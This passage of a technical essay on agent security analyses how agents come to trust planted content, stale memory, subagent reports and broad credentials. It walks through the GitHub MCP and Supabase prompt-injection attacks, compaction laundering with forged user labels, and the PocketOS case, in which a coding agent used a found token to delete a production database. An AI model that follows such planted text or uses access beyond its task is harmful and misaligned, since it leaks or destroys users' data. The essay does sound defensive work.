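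Receipts also require a harness that controls the subagent's tool calls. If another company runs the subagent, the calling agent's harness receives only the final report. The paper's fallback is to fetch every cited web page again, repeat calculations and look for inconsistent dates. This caught 78.4 percent of invented sources. These checks would do little to verify a claim about work inside a system that the calling agent can't reach.

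### A second agent as the checker

Another agent could review the report, much as programmers review each other's code. This can work well, but its value depends on whether the checker makes different mistakes. Suppose subagents are wrong in a fraction p of their reports, and each checker misses an error with probability m. Suppose also that a fraction s of the errors come from something the subagent and all the checkers share, such as a false document, so that every checker repeats them. With k checkers whose other errors are independent, the fraction of reports that are wrong and go unnoticed is

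p × [s + (1 − s) × mᵏ].

If 10 percent of reports are wrong and a checker misses 20 percent of errors, one fully independent checker reduces unnoticed errors to 2 percent of reports. If half of the errors have a cause that also makes every checker miss them, one checker reduces unnoticed errors only to 6 percent. A second checker brings this to 5.2 percent, and no number of further checkers can bring it below 5 percent.

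In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly recognized the email as a trick, but they confirmed this by messaging the owner's Discord account and getting a reply that it was still their owner. An impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer. The agents then compared their conclusions, and one called their agreement "good redundancy", but it added almost no evidence because both had relied on the same account.

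In another case, the same two agents did correct an error. A researcher had separately asked each of them to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When they later read each other's summaries, Doug pointed out that the researcher was making the same series of requests to both, apparently to learn how their systems were organized. Mira agreed to stop complying. This worked because each agent had judged the request before it saw the other's answer. But the researchers could not find Mira's decision in its memory files, so it is unclear whether it would have lasted.

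A checker for the invoice project should therefore search the code itself and run the tests, preferably without first reading that the subagent found two places. Using a different model may help with mistakes particular to one model. It would not help if both models relied only on the same false claim in the customer's issue.

The calling agent also has to act on what the checker finds. In the TrustFork tests, when another subagent contradicted the risky one, the calling agent still adopted the risky advice or let the risky subagent do the work in 72.0 percent of cases, averaged over 16 model-harness combinations. When it had to consult all four subagents, a safer answer was available in 84.0 percent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0 percent. The table gives results for the eight calling agents that Mao and colleagues tested in the OpenCode harness. The last two columns are severity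 scores, where higher is worse. Failed checking covers checks that were missing, misdirected or too late.

| Calling agent | Risky subagent prevailed despite contradiction | Failed checking | Harm at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% | 15.5 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.1% | 19.4 | 27.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | 34.3 | 12.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 31.3 | 13.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0% | 24.2 | 17.9 |
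| GLM-4.7 | 86.1% | 50.8 | 34.3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 77.7% | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 52.4 | 31.3 |

The percentages cover only runs in which another subagent contradicted the risky one, so they do not mean that most tasks went wrong. The risky subagent kept its authority after a contradiction in only 760 of the benchmark's 27,826 runs, so the rate for any one model may rest on a few dozen runs. The two Kimi models had the highest rates and the least harm, so a calling agent that ignores a contradiction does not necessarily do damage. A language model scored the runs, although it agreed fairly well with human experts on a sample of 96.

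Still, a correct objection often changes nothing, even with models from 2026, partly because it can come too late. In the run with the cleaning tool, another subagent checked the work only after the tool had deleted the directories, and the task still ended as a success. Mao and colleagues found that telling calling agents to verify before acting helped only when the harness returned enough evidence from the subagents. Hiding the subagents' names and model families helped more consistently, because the calling agent then had to rely more on what each subagent had found.

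## Credentials: holding access is taken as permission to use it

An agent can act on a planted command, a stale note or a mistaken report only if it has the access to do so. That access usually comes from a credential, such as a key, a password or a login session. Credentials differ from the other things an agent relies on because they are usually genuine. In the invoice example, the programmer created the cloud token, and the token does permit deletion. But the agent assumes, without checking, that the programmer now wants it to do whatever the token allows.

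### Authentication, authorization and intent

When the agent asks the cloud service to delete the customer archive, the service makes two checks. Authentication establishes whose token it is, and authorization establishes whether the token permits the deletion. Both can succeed even if the programmer doesn't want the archive deleted, because the service cannot check the programmer's intent.

This gap caused less trouble when people and scripts made the requests. Someone who types a delete command usually wants the deletion, and a script repeats only the steps its author chose. Shi and colleagues note that security systems have historically used authorization as a proxy for trust, on the assumption that anyone with valid access would behave predictably. An agent chooses its actions during the task, partly from what it has just read, so its access is much weaker evidence that anyone wants the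 action.

It also matters how the agent got the credential. The programmer issued the cloud token to the agent for a purpose, even if the token permits more than that purpose requires. But an agent that can read files on the programmer's machine may come across tokens that other programs left in settings files and logs. If it uses one of these, which nobody decided to give it, it treats permission to read a file as permission to do whatever the token allows.

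### A broad token and a planted issue

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that depended on a credential the user had issued. GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories, and its MCP server lets an agent work with them. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works through the user's account, so the agent can also access private information. The attack has four steps.

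1. The attacker opens an issue in the user's public repository, as anyone may, and puts instructions for an agent in it.
2. The user asks their agent to look at the open issues in that repository.
3. The agent fetches the issues, follows the instructions and reads the user's private repositories.
4. The agent copies what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository, where anyone can read it.

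Invariant Labs carried this out on demonstration repositories with Claude 4 Opus in Claude Desktop. The agent disclosed the user's salary, their plan to move to South America and details of private projects. By default, the application asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow calls and then stop watching.

The planted issue started the attack, but the breadth of the agent's access determined what the user lost. If the agent's token had covered only the public repository, the same instructions could not have revealed anything private, although the agent might still have damaged the public code. Invariant Labs recommends limiting access like this, but says that token permissions are often too rigid for agents. It proposes, and sells, software that enforces rules on an agent's tool calls, such as allowing it only one repository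 per session. That rule would have stopped the attack at the third step, but it would also stop a programmer's agent from making the same correction in two repositories in one session.

Models have become much better at refusing such instructions since May 2025. But Invariant Labs also concluded that GitHub alone cannot fix the problem by changing its server. That conclusion does not depend on how often the attack works, because the server receives valid requests made with the user's own access.

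A few weeks later, researchers at General Analysis described a similar attack on Supabase, a database service (summarized in Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). A developer asks a coding agent to list the latest support tickets, and the agent reads them using a role called service_role. This role bypasses all the row-level security rules that developers write to control which rows of a table each user may see. A customer could therefore write a ticket that told the agent to fetch private data and copy it into a field the customer could read.

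Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported such a leak and that row-level security remained fully enforced, but acknowledged that the MCP server had run with higher privileges in this case. Both statements can be true because the rules worked for every role they covered, which did not include the one the agent was using. Access also extends to all of a user's projects unless the user selects one, according to Supabase's documentation page *Model context protocol (MCP)*.

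Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model, and found that this reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. It also offered a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from copying data back into the ticket but not from leaking it through another tool. Supabase's main advice was never to connect an agent to production data, the live data a business runs on. It also planned to introduce access tokens limited to particular tools and data.

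### PocketOS: a token the agent found

On April 24, 2026 (the date given by the AI Incident Database), an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. No attacker was involved. The next day, the company's founder described the incident (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and its cloud provider, Railway, published its own account soon afterward (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The two accounts agree on the main facts.

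The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging (test) environment when it ran into a credential that did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume on Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to request the deletion, and Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

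The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the data by April 27, apparently in full.

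Abdelwahab writes, "The request was authenticated, and our API honored it", as it would have honored a request from a person or an automated script. Railway's web dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. The same mistake could now be undone, but the delay doesn't establish whether anyone wanted the deletion.

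Crane claims that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one gives full control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, and that the token the agent used covered the whole account because Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious. Crane appears to be wrong about environments and resources, but he may be right about operations. Railway's ordinary tokens differ in which projects they cover, and Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside applications that a user has authorized. If the web domains belonged to the production environment, even the narrowest ordinary token for managing them might have allowed the agent to delete the production database.

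When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. The agent wrote this after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent requested the deletion, but it does confirm that the agent's instructions included a rule against destructive commands. That rule was text for the model to follow, and nothing enforced it. Crane concludes that the token system and the services that carry out destructive operations must enforce such rules.

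Agents can do similar damage with access that somebody did give them. On Railway's support forum, a customer (johanstivenrengifo, in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*) reported that Railway's built-in agent, when asked to analyze a connection error, deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty database. Nobody seems to have confirmed this report independently. It also seems to conflict with Railway's statement that its agent stages all destructive operations for the user to review, unless the customer approved the change without reading it. Keeping stray tokens away from agents would have prevented the PocketOS deletion but, if the report is accurate, not this one.

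### A rule that weighs trust against risk

In December 2025, Shi and colleagues attributed such failures to a trust-authorization mismatch, their name for the gap between an agent's fixed permissions and its changing reliability. They propose that the system should decide on each action as it comes up, using a ratio:

T(B) × T(I) / R ≥ θ

T(B) is trust in the agent's beliefs, T(I) is trust in its intention, R is the risk of the action, and θ is a threshold. The scores run from 0 to 1 and have parts of their own:

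- **Belief.** T(B) multiplies three scores: how reliable the sources are, how certain the model is, and how consistent its conclusions are when it reasons about the same question several times.
- **Intention.** T(I) multiplies the trustworthiness of the tool by the safety of what the tool is likely to return.
- **Risk.** R is the highest of three scores: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how much else it could affect.

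The agent proceeds if the ratio reaches an upper threshold. The system blocks the action if the ratio is below a lower threshold, and asks the user if it is between the two.

Suppose the upper threshold is 1.2 and the lower one is 1.0. The table applies the rule to reading a source file and deleting a database, first at the programmer's request and then because of text in a customer's issue. The scores are invented for illustration.

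| Action and prompt | T(B) | T(I) | R | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file, programmer's request | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | Proceed |
| Read a file, customer's issue | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | Proceed |
| Delete a database, programmer's request | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Block |
| Delete a database, customer's issue | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | Block |

The rule lets the agent read files even on weak evidence, and it stops a stranger from having the database deleted. But it also blocks the programmer's own order. Since neither trust score can exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1/R. With an upper threshold of 1.2, no action with a risk above about 0.83 can go ahead without the user, however good the evidence. For those actions the rule works much like a fixed list of operations that always need approval, which may be a good idea but does not require measuring trust.

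The same problem affects both cases that Shi and colleagues work through. In one, a phone agent trying to buy tickets taps the screen far faster than a person could, and payment and messaging services freeze the user's accounts. The ratio is 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.2, below the threshold of 1.2. In the other, hidden text in an advertisement tells an agent to transfer money, and the ratio is 0.09 × 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.027, below the threshold of 1.5. With perfect trust the ratios would be 1.11 and 1.0, so both actions would still fall below their thresholds. Even an agent that bought tickets at human speed would fall below the threshold, so the cases do not show that the trust scores can separate good actions from bad ones.

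It is also unclear where the numbers would come from. Shi and colleagues assign them by hand in both cases. They rank sources from the system's developers and the authenticated user at the top to unverified outsiders at the bottom, but a ranking does not determine whether a company document should score 0.8 or 0.5. They would take the model's certainty from the probabilities it assigns to its own output, but a model can be certain and wrong. Repeated reasoning would not expose a false note either, if the model reads the same note every time. They acknowledge that an attacker might be able to fake low uncertainty, and they present the framework as a way to organize research and do not claim it is ready to install.

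A company can work out in advance which operations it could not undo, but to score the risk of one, the system also has to know what data it would affect. In the PocketOS case, the agent was working on its owner's task, nobody had planted any text, and it was calling the cloud provider's real API, so the trust scores might well have been high. If the system had also wrongly classified the volume as staging, it might have set the risk at 0.3, giving 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 2.7, which is high enough to proceed. To score the risk correctly, it would have needed a reliable record of what the volume contained, from a source other than the agent. With that record, a simple rule against deleting production data would have been enough.

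### What the undecidability proof establishes

Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that fixed permissions must fail. It relies on the halting problem, a classic result in computer science that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

1. Suppose there were a perfect verifier that could determine, for any agent, whether it would ever attempt an action outside its permissions.
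2. Take any program M and any input w. Build an agent that ignores all outside instructions, runs M on w, and attempts a forbidden deletion only if M stops.
3. If the verifier classifies this agent as unsafe, M must eventually stop. If it classifies the agent as safe, M must run forever.
4. The verifier would therefore solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such verifier exists.

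The argument is valid for an idealized agent with unlimited time and memory. Real agents have limits on both, so the question is answerable in principle, though an exhaustive search would usually take far too much computation. The proof rules out only a method that works for all agents, so it may still be possible to verify a particular, simple one.

More importantly, the proof is about predicting what an agent will do, and permissions do not depend on prediction. Suppose the operating system blocks the agent in the second step from deleting anything. No general method can determine whether the agent will ever try, but any attempt would fail. A monitor that checks each action just before it runs can block every forbidden action without solving the halting problem, as long as every action has to pass through it.

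Shi and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that checking the next step is not enough, because a harmless command that lists files may prepare for a destructive one, and foreseeing that would require simulating everything the agent does next. But the monitor can allow the first command and block the destructive one when the agent issues it. Their objection is stronger when every step is permitted and only the combination does harm, as in the GitHub attack, where the agent read a private repository and then opened a public pull request. A monitor that tracked data between calls could block that combination, but only if someone had forbidden it in advance.

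A monitor still cannot tell when an agent takes a permitted action for the wrong reason. If Crane had asked for that volume to be deleted, the agent could have sent exactly the same request with the same token, so no amount of computing power would let a monitor distinguish the two cases from the request alone. A monitor that also received the user's instructions would have to interpret them, and someone who asks an agent to fix a staging environment may or may not be willing to lose a volume in the process. These limits come from missing information and uncertain interpretation, and the halting problem does not explain them.

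### Narrower, shorter and brokered credentials

A task-scoped credential limits an agent to certain operations on certain objects. Because it permits little beyond the task, a monitor has to infer the agent's intent less often. For the invoice bug, the programmer could create a token that only allows uploads to one test folder. If a customer's issue or an old note then led the agent to attempt a deletion, the cloud service would block it. But if the tests turn out to require clearing the folder first, the agent has to stop and ask for more access, and people who get tired of being asked tend to issue broad tokens. The agent can also still misuse the access it has, for instance by uploading customer records to the test folder.

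Short-lived credentials, which expire after minutes or hours, would have done little to slow the PocketOS agent once it had a working token, because the deletion took nine seconds. They help more with tokens that agents find, since a token created months earlier for managing domains would no longer have worked. Railway now has an MCP server that issues short-lived tokens, keeps none on the user's disk, and lets the user choose which workspaces and projects to open to the agent. An agent can still call a permitted tool at the wrong moment or on the wrong object, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

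In September 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, finalized guidance to help organizations keep tokens from attackers (NIST, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), the guidance covers how long tokens should last and how to revoke them, record their use and prevent the reuse of stolen ones. It focuses mainly on theft and forgery, as in an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. It deals mostly with tokens that carry a certain kind of digital signature, and covers systems without them only where relevant. These measures protect against the use of a token by someone other than its rightful holder, but in the GitHub case the holder's own agent did the harm.

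Another approach is to keep the credential away from the agent. The agent sends its request to a credential broker, a separate program that holds the token, checks the request against rules and carries out the operation itself if they allow it. Project Navi, a company that responded to a NIST consultation, proposed such a design for coding agents. The design puts the agent, the broker and a program with the necessary privileges in three separate containers, and grants access as a lease.

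A broker prevents the agent from copying a token into a message or using it for operations the broker does not offer. It also gives the firm a single place to apply rules and record requests. However, it needs a good rule for each operation, and it cannot check the agent's reason for requesting a permitted one. It would not have helped PocketOS if a second token had remained in a readable file. To make the broker the only route, the firm also has to run the agent in a sandbox that contains no such files. Because the broker holds the credentials an attacker would want, it has to be much harder to break into than the agent.

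A broker or cloud service may also require evidence of which program is requesting a secret before releasing it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys hardware that can provide this evidence. The agent runs in a protected part of the processor, and the hardware produces a signed statement of which code is running there and on what kind of platform. The broker can then refuse any program it does not recognize. This setup protects credentials even from the company that operates the servers. But an agent running the expected code can still follow a planted instruction or decide to delete the wrong volume.

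### Delegation to subagents

When an agent starts a subagent, the simplest arrangement is to let it use the same credentials. In the invoice example, the subagent that looks for rounding code would then also be able to delete the customer archive, although it only needs to read source files. A safer arrangement narrows the access at each step, so that

subagent's rights ⊆ agent's rights ⊆ user's rights,

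where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The programmer may delete files, the agent may upload and read them, and the subagent may only read them. Each service should also receive a record of the chain, meaning who asked whom, so that it can apply the narrowest set of rights. Without that record, a subagent that may only read could ask a more powerful agent to write on its behalf, which would be Hardy's compiler problem again.

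Several technical standards provide parts of this. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese article about a NIST post from August 2026, describes four of them.

- **Rich Authorization Requests** let a program ask for detailed permissions, such as uploading to a particular folder, where it might otherwise ask for general access to storage.
- **Transaction Tokens** pass the details of an authorization along a chain of calls.
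- **AuthZEN** defines a common way for programs to consult an outside service that decides whether to allow an action.
- **DPoP** reduces the risk that someone who steals a token can use it elsewhere, by tying it to a secret key that its rightful holder must also have.

A complete record of the chain would show that the programmer authorized the agent and the agent authorized the subagent, but not whether the subagent's task served the programmer's request. A compromised agent can follow the correct authorization steps while delegating a harmful task. The chain also often crosses company boundaries, and each company has to trust the others' software to report the chain correctly. Forough and colleagues list hardware verification across such chains as an open problem, and find no established framework that combines the existing pieces to cover the whole chain.

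### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST began to address these questions in February 2026 with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a project that is meant to show how organizations can apply existing identity standards to agents. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in the post *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong foundation of this kind. Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI* quotes the post's warning that credential sharing, static tokens, overly broad access and too many requests for human approval would "resurrect vulnerabilities" that specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate.

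The August post covers some of the problems in the PocketOS case. According to @IT's summary, agents may find credentials left in their environment and use them to gain more access, and an agent running under its user's account on a local machine can act broadly in that user's name. NIST expects people to keep using agents locally and suggests running them in strict sandboxes. It also doubts that human approval can make up for broad access, because users who get frequent requests start to approve them by reflex. As an alternative, it describes a "flight plan", a set of actions that someone approves in advance, so that the system can stop the agent if it tries anything else.

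A flight plan records what the user wants better than a token does. For the PocketOS task, it might have allowed changes only to staging. It would still need a more reliable way to identify the staging volumes than the agent's guess. It also has to be broad enough for the agent to handle surprises, such as a credential that does not match, but the broader it gets, the more it resembles an ordinary broad permission.

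On October 27, 2026, NIST published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the concept paper had drawn more than 600 responses. Under the principles, each agent has its own identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. People are involved when the stakes are higher, and the agent cannot alter the record of its actions. An agent's permissions are decided separately from what it tries to do. NIST says that preventing a confused deputy takes several of these measures together.

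A separate identity would let a service treat agents differently from people. For example, Railway could have required a person to confirm any deletion an agent requested, if it had been able to tell that an agent was asking. But the PocketOS agent used a token that the company had created for its own purposes, so it appeared under the token owner's identity. Tying each token to a key could prevent this, but only if the agent cannot reach the key as well. On a local machine, both may be in files that the user's account can read. Consumers have no company directory in which to register their agents, and @IT reports that there is still no settled way to tell a consumer from their agent.

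According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy all ten principles. NIST plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings, followed by a practical guide.

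## Whether the five assumptions are one failure

When a cloud service receives a request to delete something, the reason for the request may come from text several steps back that the service never receives. A sentence can pass through content, a tool, memory, a subagent and a credential before it does any harm. If the information needed to check it is lost in the same way at each step, one fix might cover all five assumptions.

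### From an issue to a deletion

Suppose the customer's issue in the invoice example includes the sentence "The folder archive-2025 holds only test invoices, and support clears it before each test run." In fact, the folder holds last year's real invoices.

1. **The sentence becomes a tool argument.** The agent copies the folder's name into a call that lists its files. A check would need to know who supplied the name and whether that person may choose which folders the agent opens. This information still exists, because the issue is in the context window and the tracker knows the customer's account. But a guard that receives only the call sees a folder name without a source.
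2. **The claim becomes a note.** The list shows several hundred invoices, which could be real or test ones. The agent saves the line "archive-2025 holds test invoices, clear before test runs." A check would need to know that a customer made the claim and that the list did not confirm it. Both facts are still in the context window, unless compaction has removed them, but the note records neither.
3. **The note becomes an instruction.** Three weeks later, the programmer asks for the invoice tests. The agent loads the note and tells a subagent to clear the folder and run them. A check would need to know whether the programmer asked for the folder to be cleared. The calling agent can still see that the programmer asked only for tests, but the subagent cannot. Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, describe the same gap in A2A, a common standard for communication between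 agents, where an agent knows only its immediate caller.
4. **The instruction becomes an action.** The subagent requests the deletion with the cloud token. The service would need to know whether the programmer wants this folder deleted. It has the token, its permissions and the files, but not the programmer's request, the note or the issue. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorized.

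A check on where the sentence came from works best when the agent writes the note. The sentence can do little harm at that point, but the evidence of its source is strongest then and is gone by the time of the deletion. Anyone who opens the files can still see that they are real invoices, so the best time to check whether the sentence is true is just before the deletion. The chain can also start in the middle, if a script like MemoryTrap's writes the note directly.

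### Trust laundering

Restating untrusted data, or mixing it with other data, can make it look like the system's own, which is called trust laundering. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from merely losing the source. The agent lost the source when it left the customer out of its note. When the subagent received the claim as an order in the user's role, the claim also gained an authority the customer never had.

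Sometimes the harness itself makes untrusted text look as if it came from the user. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested the summarizing step of nine open-source coding agents. Before summarizing a conversation, five of the harnesses flatten it into one plain string, with a text label in front of each message to show who wrote it. They do not neutralize such labels inside files or web pages, so an attacker can write a line there that starts with the user's label and approves running a certain script.

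With these five harnesses, the summary presented the forged line as the user's words in 87 to 100 percent of trials. The other four keep each message's role in a separate field, which text cannot imitate, and the same attack never worked on them. Their summaries often still included the forged command, but attributed it to a document. In the five vulnerable harnesses, the fault lay more in the summarizing model's input, which attributed the line to the user, than in the model, whose task was to record the user's wishes.

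Dabirsiaghi, who works for the software security company Pixee, mostly ran the harnesses' summarizing prompts and code outside the finished products. In a live test of one product, pi, the agent ran the attacker's command about half the time when the forged line was present, and never in matched sessions without it.

Laundering can happen without a forged label. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), language models condensed material from one task into memory for another. A web page might suggest resuming a workflow, for example, and the saved memory would describe that workflow as the user's own. In cases based on AgentDojo, an agent security benchmark, every model gave outside material this kind of false standing in at least 95.8 percent of its memories. Dabirsiaghi, who used stronger models, found no laundering when the roles stayed in separate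 fields. The results may differ because Xu and Xiao's models were fairly small and their prompts did not ask them to track sources.

Condensing text can have a similar effect without an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that summaries dropped the information that a claim was unverified in 10 to 13 percent of cases, and memory notes did so in 36 to 90 percent, depending on the model.

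Xu and colleagues propose a rule that restating a claim must never raise its authority:

authority of a claim ≤ lowest authority among its sources.

The only exception is when the platform has recorded the user's confirmation for that particular use. The platform keeps the labels outside the text, so a memory cannot gain authority by containing the words "user-confirmed". In the researchers' tests, this rule stopped every unauthorized high-risk action, provided the platform had labelled every source and confirmation correctly.

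*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) identifies two routes besides an agent's own summaries. A trusted tool can echo untrusted text, as the issue tracker does when it returns the customer's sentence. Repetition can also be mistaken for corroboration, for example if the customer makes the same claim from three accounts.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes a form of laundering that involves no outsider. Suppose the agent queries a risk assessment tool about whether it may empty the folder. The tool is only another language model, and it answers yes without anyone having checked the folder. The harness then records this guess in the same form as a database result. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that the channel a claim arrives through is no reason to believe it. Their paper is theoretical and contains no measurements.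 They propose labelling each tool by whether it observes the world, computes from observations or generates text. The labels would expose the guess, but they would not catch a wrong count from a real database.

### The case for a common cause

The argument for a common cause is that data moves through an agent without a record of who it came from and what that person has the authority to decide. The note does not name the customer, and a tool's description has no limit on which other tools its instructions may apply to. The subagent cannot tell whose order it has received, and the token does not record why the programmer created it. If everything the agent handled carried a record of its source and that source's authority, each component could check the record before relying on the data.

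Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, calls this pattern trust inheritance, in which a later stage accepts an earlier stage's output without checking it independently. The paper sorts 41 failure patterns by mechanism. An online summary, *Research: Unvalidated Trust in LLMs and agent pipelines*, gives examples. In one, a model treats a setting inside a block of data as an instruction and writes code to carry it out. In another, a harmless remark sets a rule that takes effect later in the conversation.

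Schwarz ran the tests in August and September 2025 on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a DeepSeek model and a small offline model. The tests were text conversations without tools, and Schwarz did not execute anything the models wrote. They show that models turn hints into plans and code, which is how the customer's sentence would start to influence the agent. But they don't show one part of a working agent trusting something because another part had accepted it unchecked. Schwarz infers that from the models' output, and the summary's stated confidence is medium.

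*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to complete agents. In its hypothetical example, a developer asks OpenClaw to summarize recent GitHub issues. Hidden instructions in one issue lead the agent to send out the developer's cloud credentials and delete the project's history, and the logs show only ordinary tool calls. Chen and colleagues call this "a failure of trust decomposition". They argue that an agent combines parties that deserve different amounts of trust and lets them all act with the developer's access.

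They identify seven trust boundaries, which lie between:

- user and agent
- outside content and agent
- planning and execution
- agent and tool
- running program and host machine
- memory and future sessions
- supply chain and organization

Content, tools, memory and credentials all fit somewhere on this list. Subagents have no boundary of their own, although Chen and colleagues include abuse of delegation among their types of failure.

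Their review of 50 papers through March 2026 supports the claim that agents rarely keep provenance. Of the 12 defenses they compared, 11 controlled tool calls and none protected the integrity of memory. None of the 10 benchmarks measured whether actions and saved memories had a verifiable source. MemLineage and PerMIT have since begun to address the lack of defenses for memory, but the June survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) still found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of provenance.

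This shows that provenance records are missing, but not that restoring them would be enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the GitHub scenario to missing access limits and isolation as well as missing provenance. The laundering experiments also suggest more than one cause. In Dabirsiaghi's tests, the harness discarded the record of the text's source before the model read the text, whereas Ye and colleagues found that models can misjudge a source even when the harness has labelled it correctly.

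### Harm without a lost label

Several failures in earlier sections would happen even if every label were present and correct. The table compares them with a planted command, which a label would help stop.

| What the agent relies on | What a correct label would show | What would prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's command in an issue | A customer, who may not give commands | Enforcing the label |
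| A restaurant's claim that a spicy dish is mild | The restaurant, which may describe its food | Evidence from other diners |
| An old note that a folder is disposable | The agent, which looked there in spring | Looking again |
| A database count that ignores a filter | A reputable database | Testing the count against a known rule |
| A cloud token that permits deletion | The programmer, who issued it | A narrower token |

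Defenders of the common cause could reply that these labels are incomplete, and that a better one would give the note an expiry date and the token a purpose. This would help in some cases, but an expiry date is a guess about when the folder's contents will change. And if the label has to contain everything an agent might need to know, the supposed common cause only restates the definition of implicit trust, which is that nothing has checked the input for the way it is being used.

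Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, divide the problem into four separate requirements:

- **Instruction integrity.** Every action can be traced to an instruction from an authenticated user.
- **Data flow integrity.** Data goes only where its source permits.
- **Judgment integrity.** Irrelevant or manipulative material does not change the agent's decisions.
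- **Tool integrity.** Tools do only what they declare.

They judge that CaMeL, which takes the order of tool calls only from the user's request and tracks where data goes, fully meets the first two requirements but neither of the other two. So even a system that handles provenance well can leave an agent open to persuasion and to deceptive tools. The four requirements are also meant to address attacks, so a note written in good faith that has gone out of date may violate none of them.

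A document that is correctly labelled but wrong tests both positions. Suppose the firm's finance director misreads the customer contracts and writes that they require rounding on every line of an invoice, when they require rounding only the total. The document has a valid signature, a recent date and an accurate record that its author oversees invoicing. The agent changes the code to match, and some invoices come out a cent too high. The common-cause argument does not explain this error, because no label was lost and nobody attacked the agent.

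Even if the contracts outrank the director on this point, somebody still has to compare the two texts to discover the conflict, and that comparison is a check on content. The best clue may be the customer's issue, which reports a wrong total, but a system that ranked sources only by authority would give it little weight. PerMIT (Jiang et al.) acknowledges a similar limit, which is that people acting in good faith can still approve a bad entry.

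Labels would help after the mistake, because the firm could find every note and code change that relied on the document. Lost provenance is a convincing shared explanation for how hostile text gains authority through content, memory and subagents. Errors and excessive access more strongly suggest several causes, because even a perfect record of the source would not fix the main problem.

### Rules about combinations

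Some security rules assume that an agent may follow a stranger's instructions, whatever the cause, and limit which capabilities it has at once. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, fetch the data and send it out. If any one is missing, the theft cannot be completed. The GitHub server that Invariant Labs attacked provided all three by itself.

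This rule would not prevent the deletion of the invoice archive. Deleting the folder sends nothing outside the firm, so an agent that cannot communicate externally could still read the customer's sentence and delete it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case by adding changes of state, such as deletions. Under this rule, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in a session, unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

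- **A.** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B.** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that reads issues filed by strangers while it holds a token for the invoice archive has all three properties, so it would need supervision. An agent may also change which properties it has during a session if the change breaks the path of an attack. For instance, it could search the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

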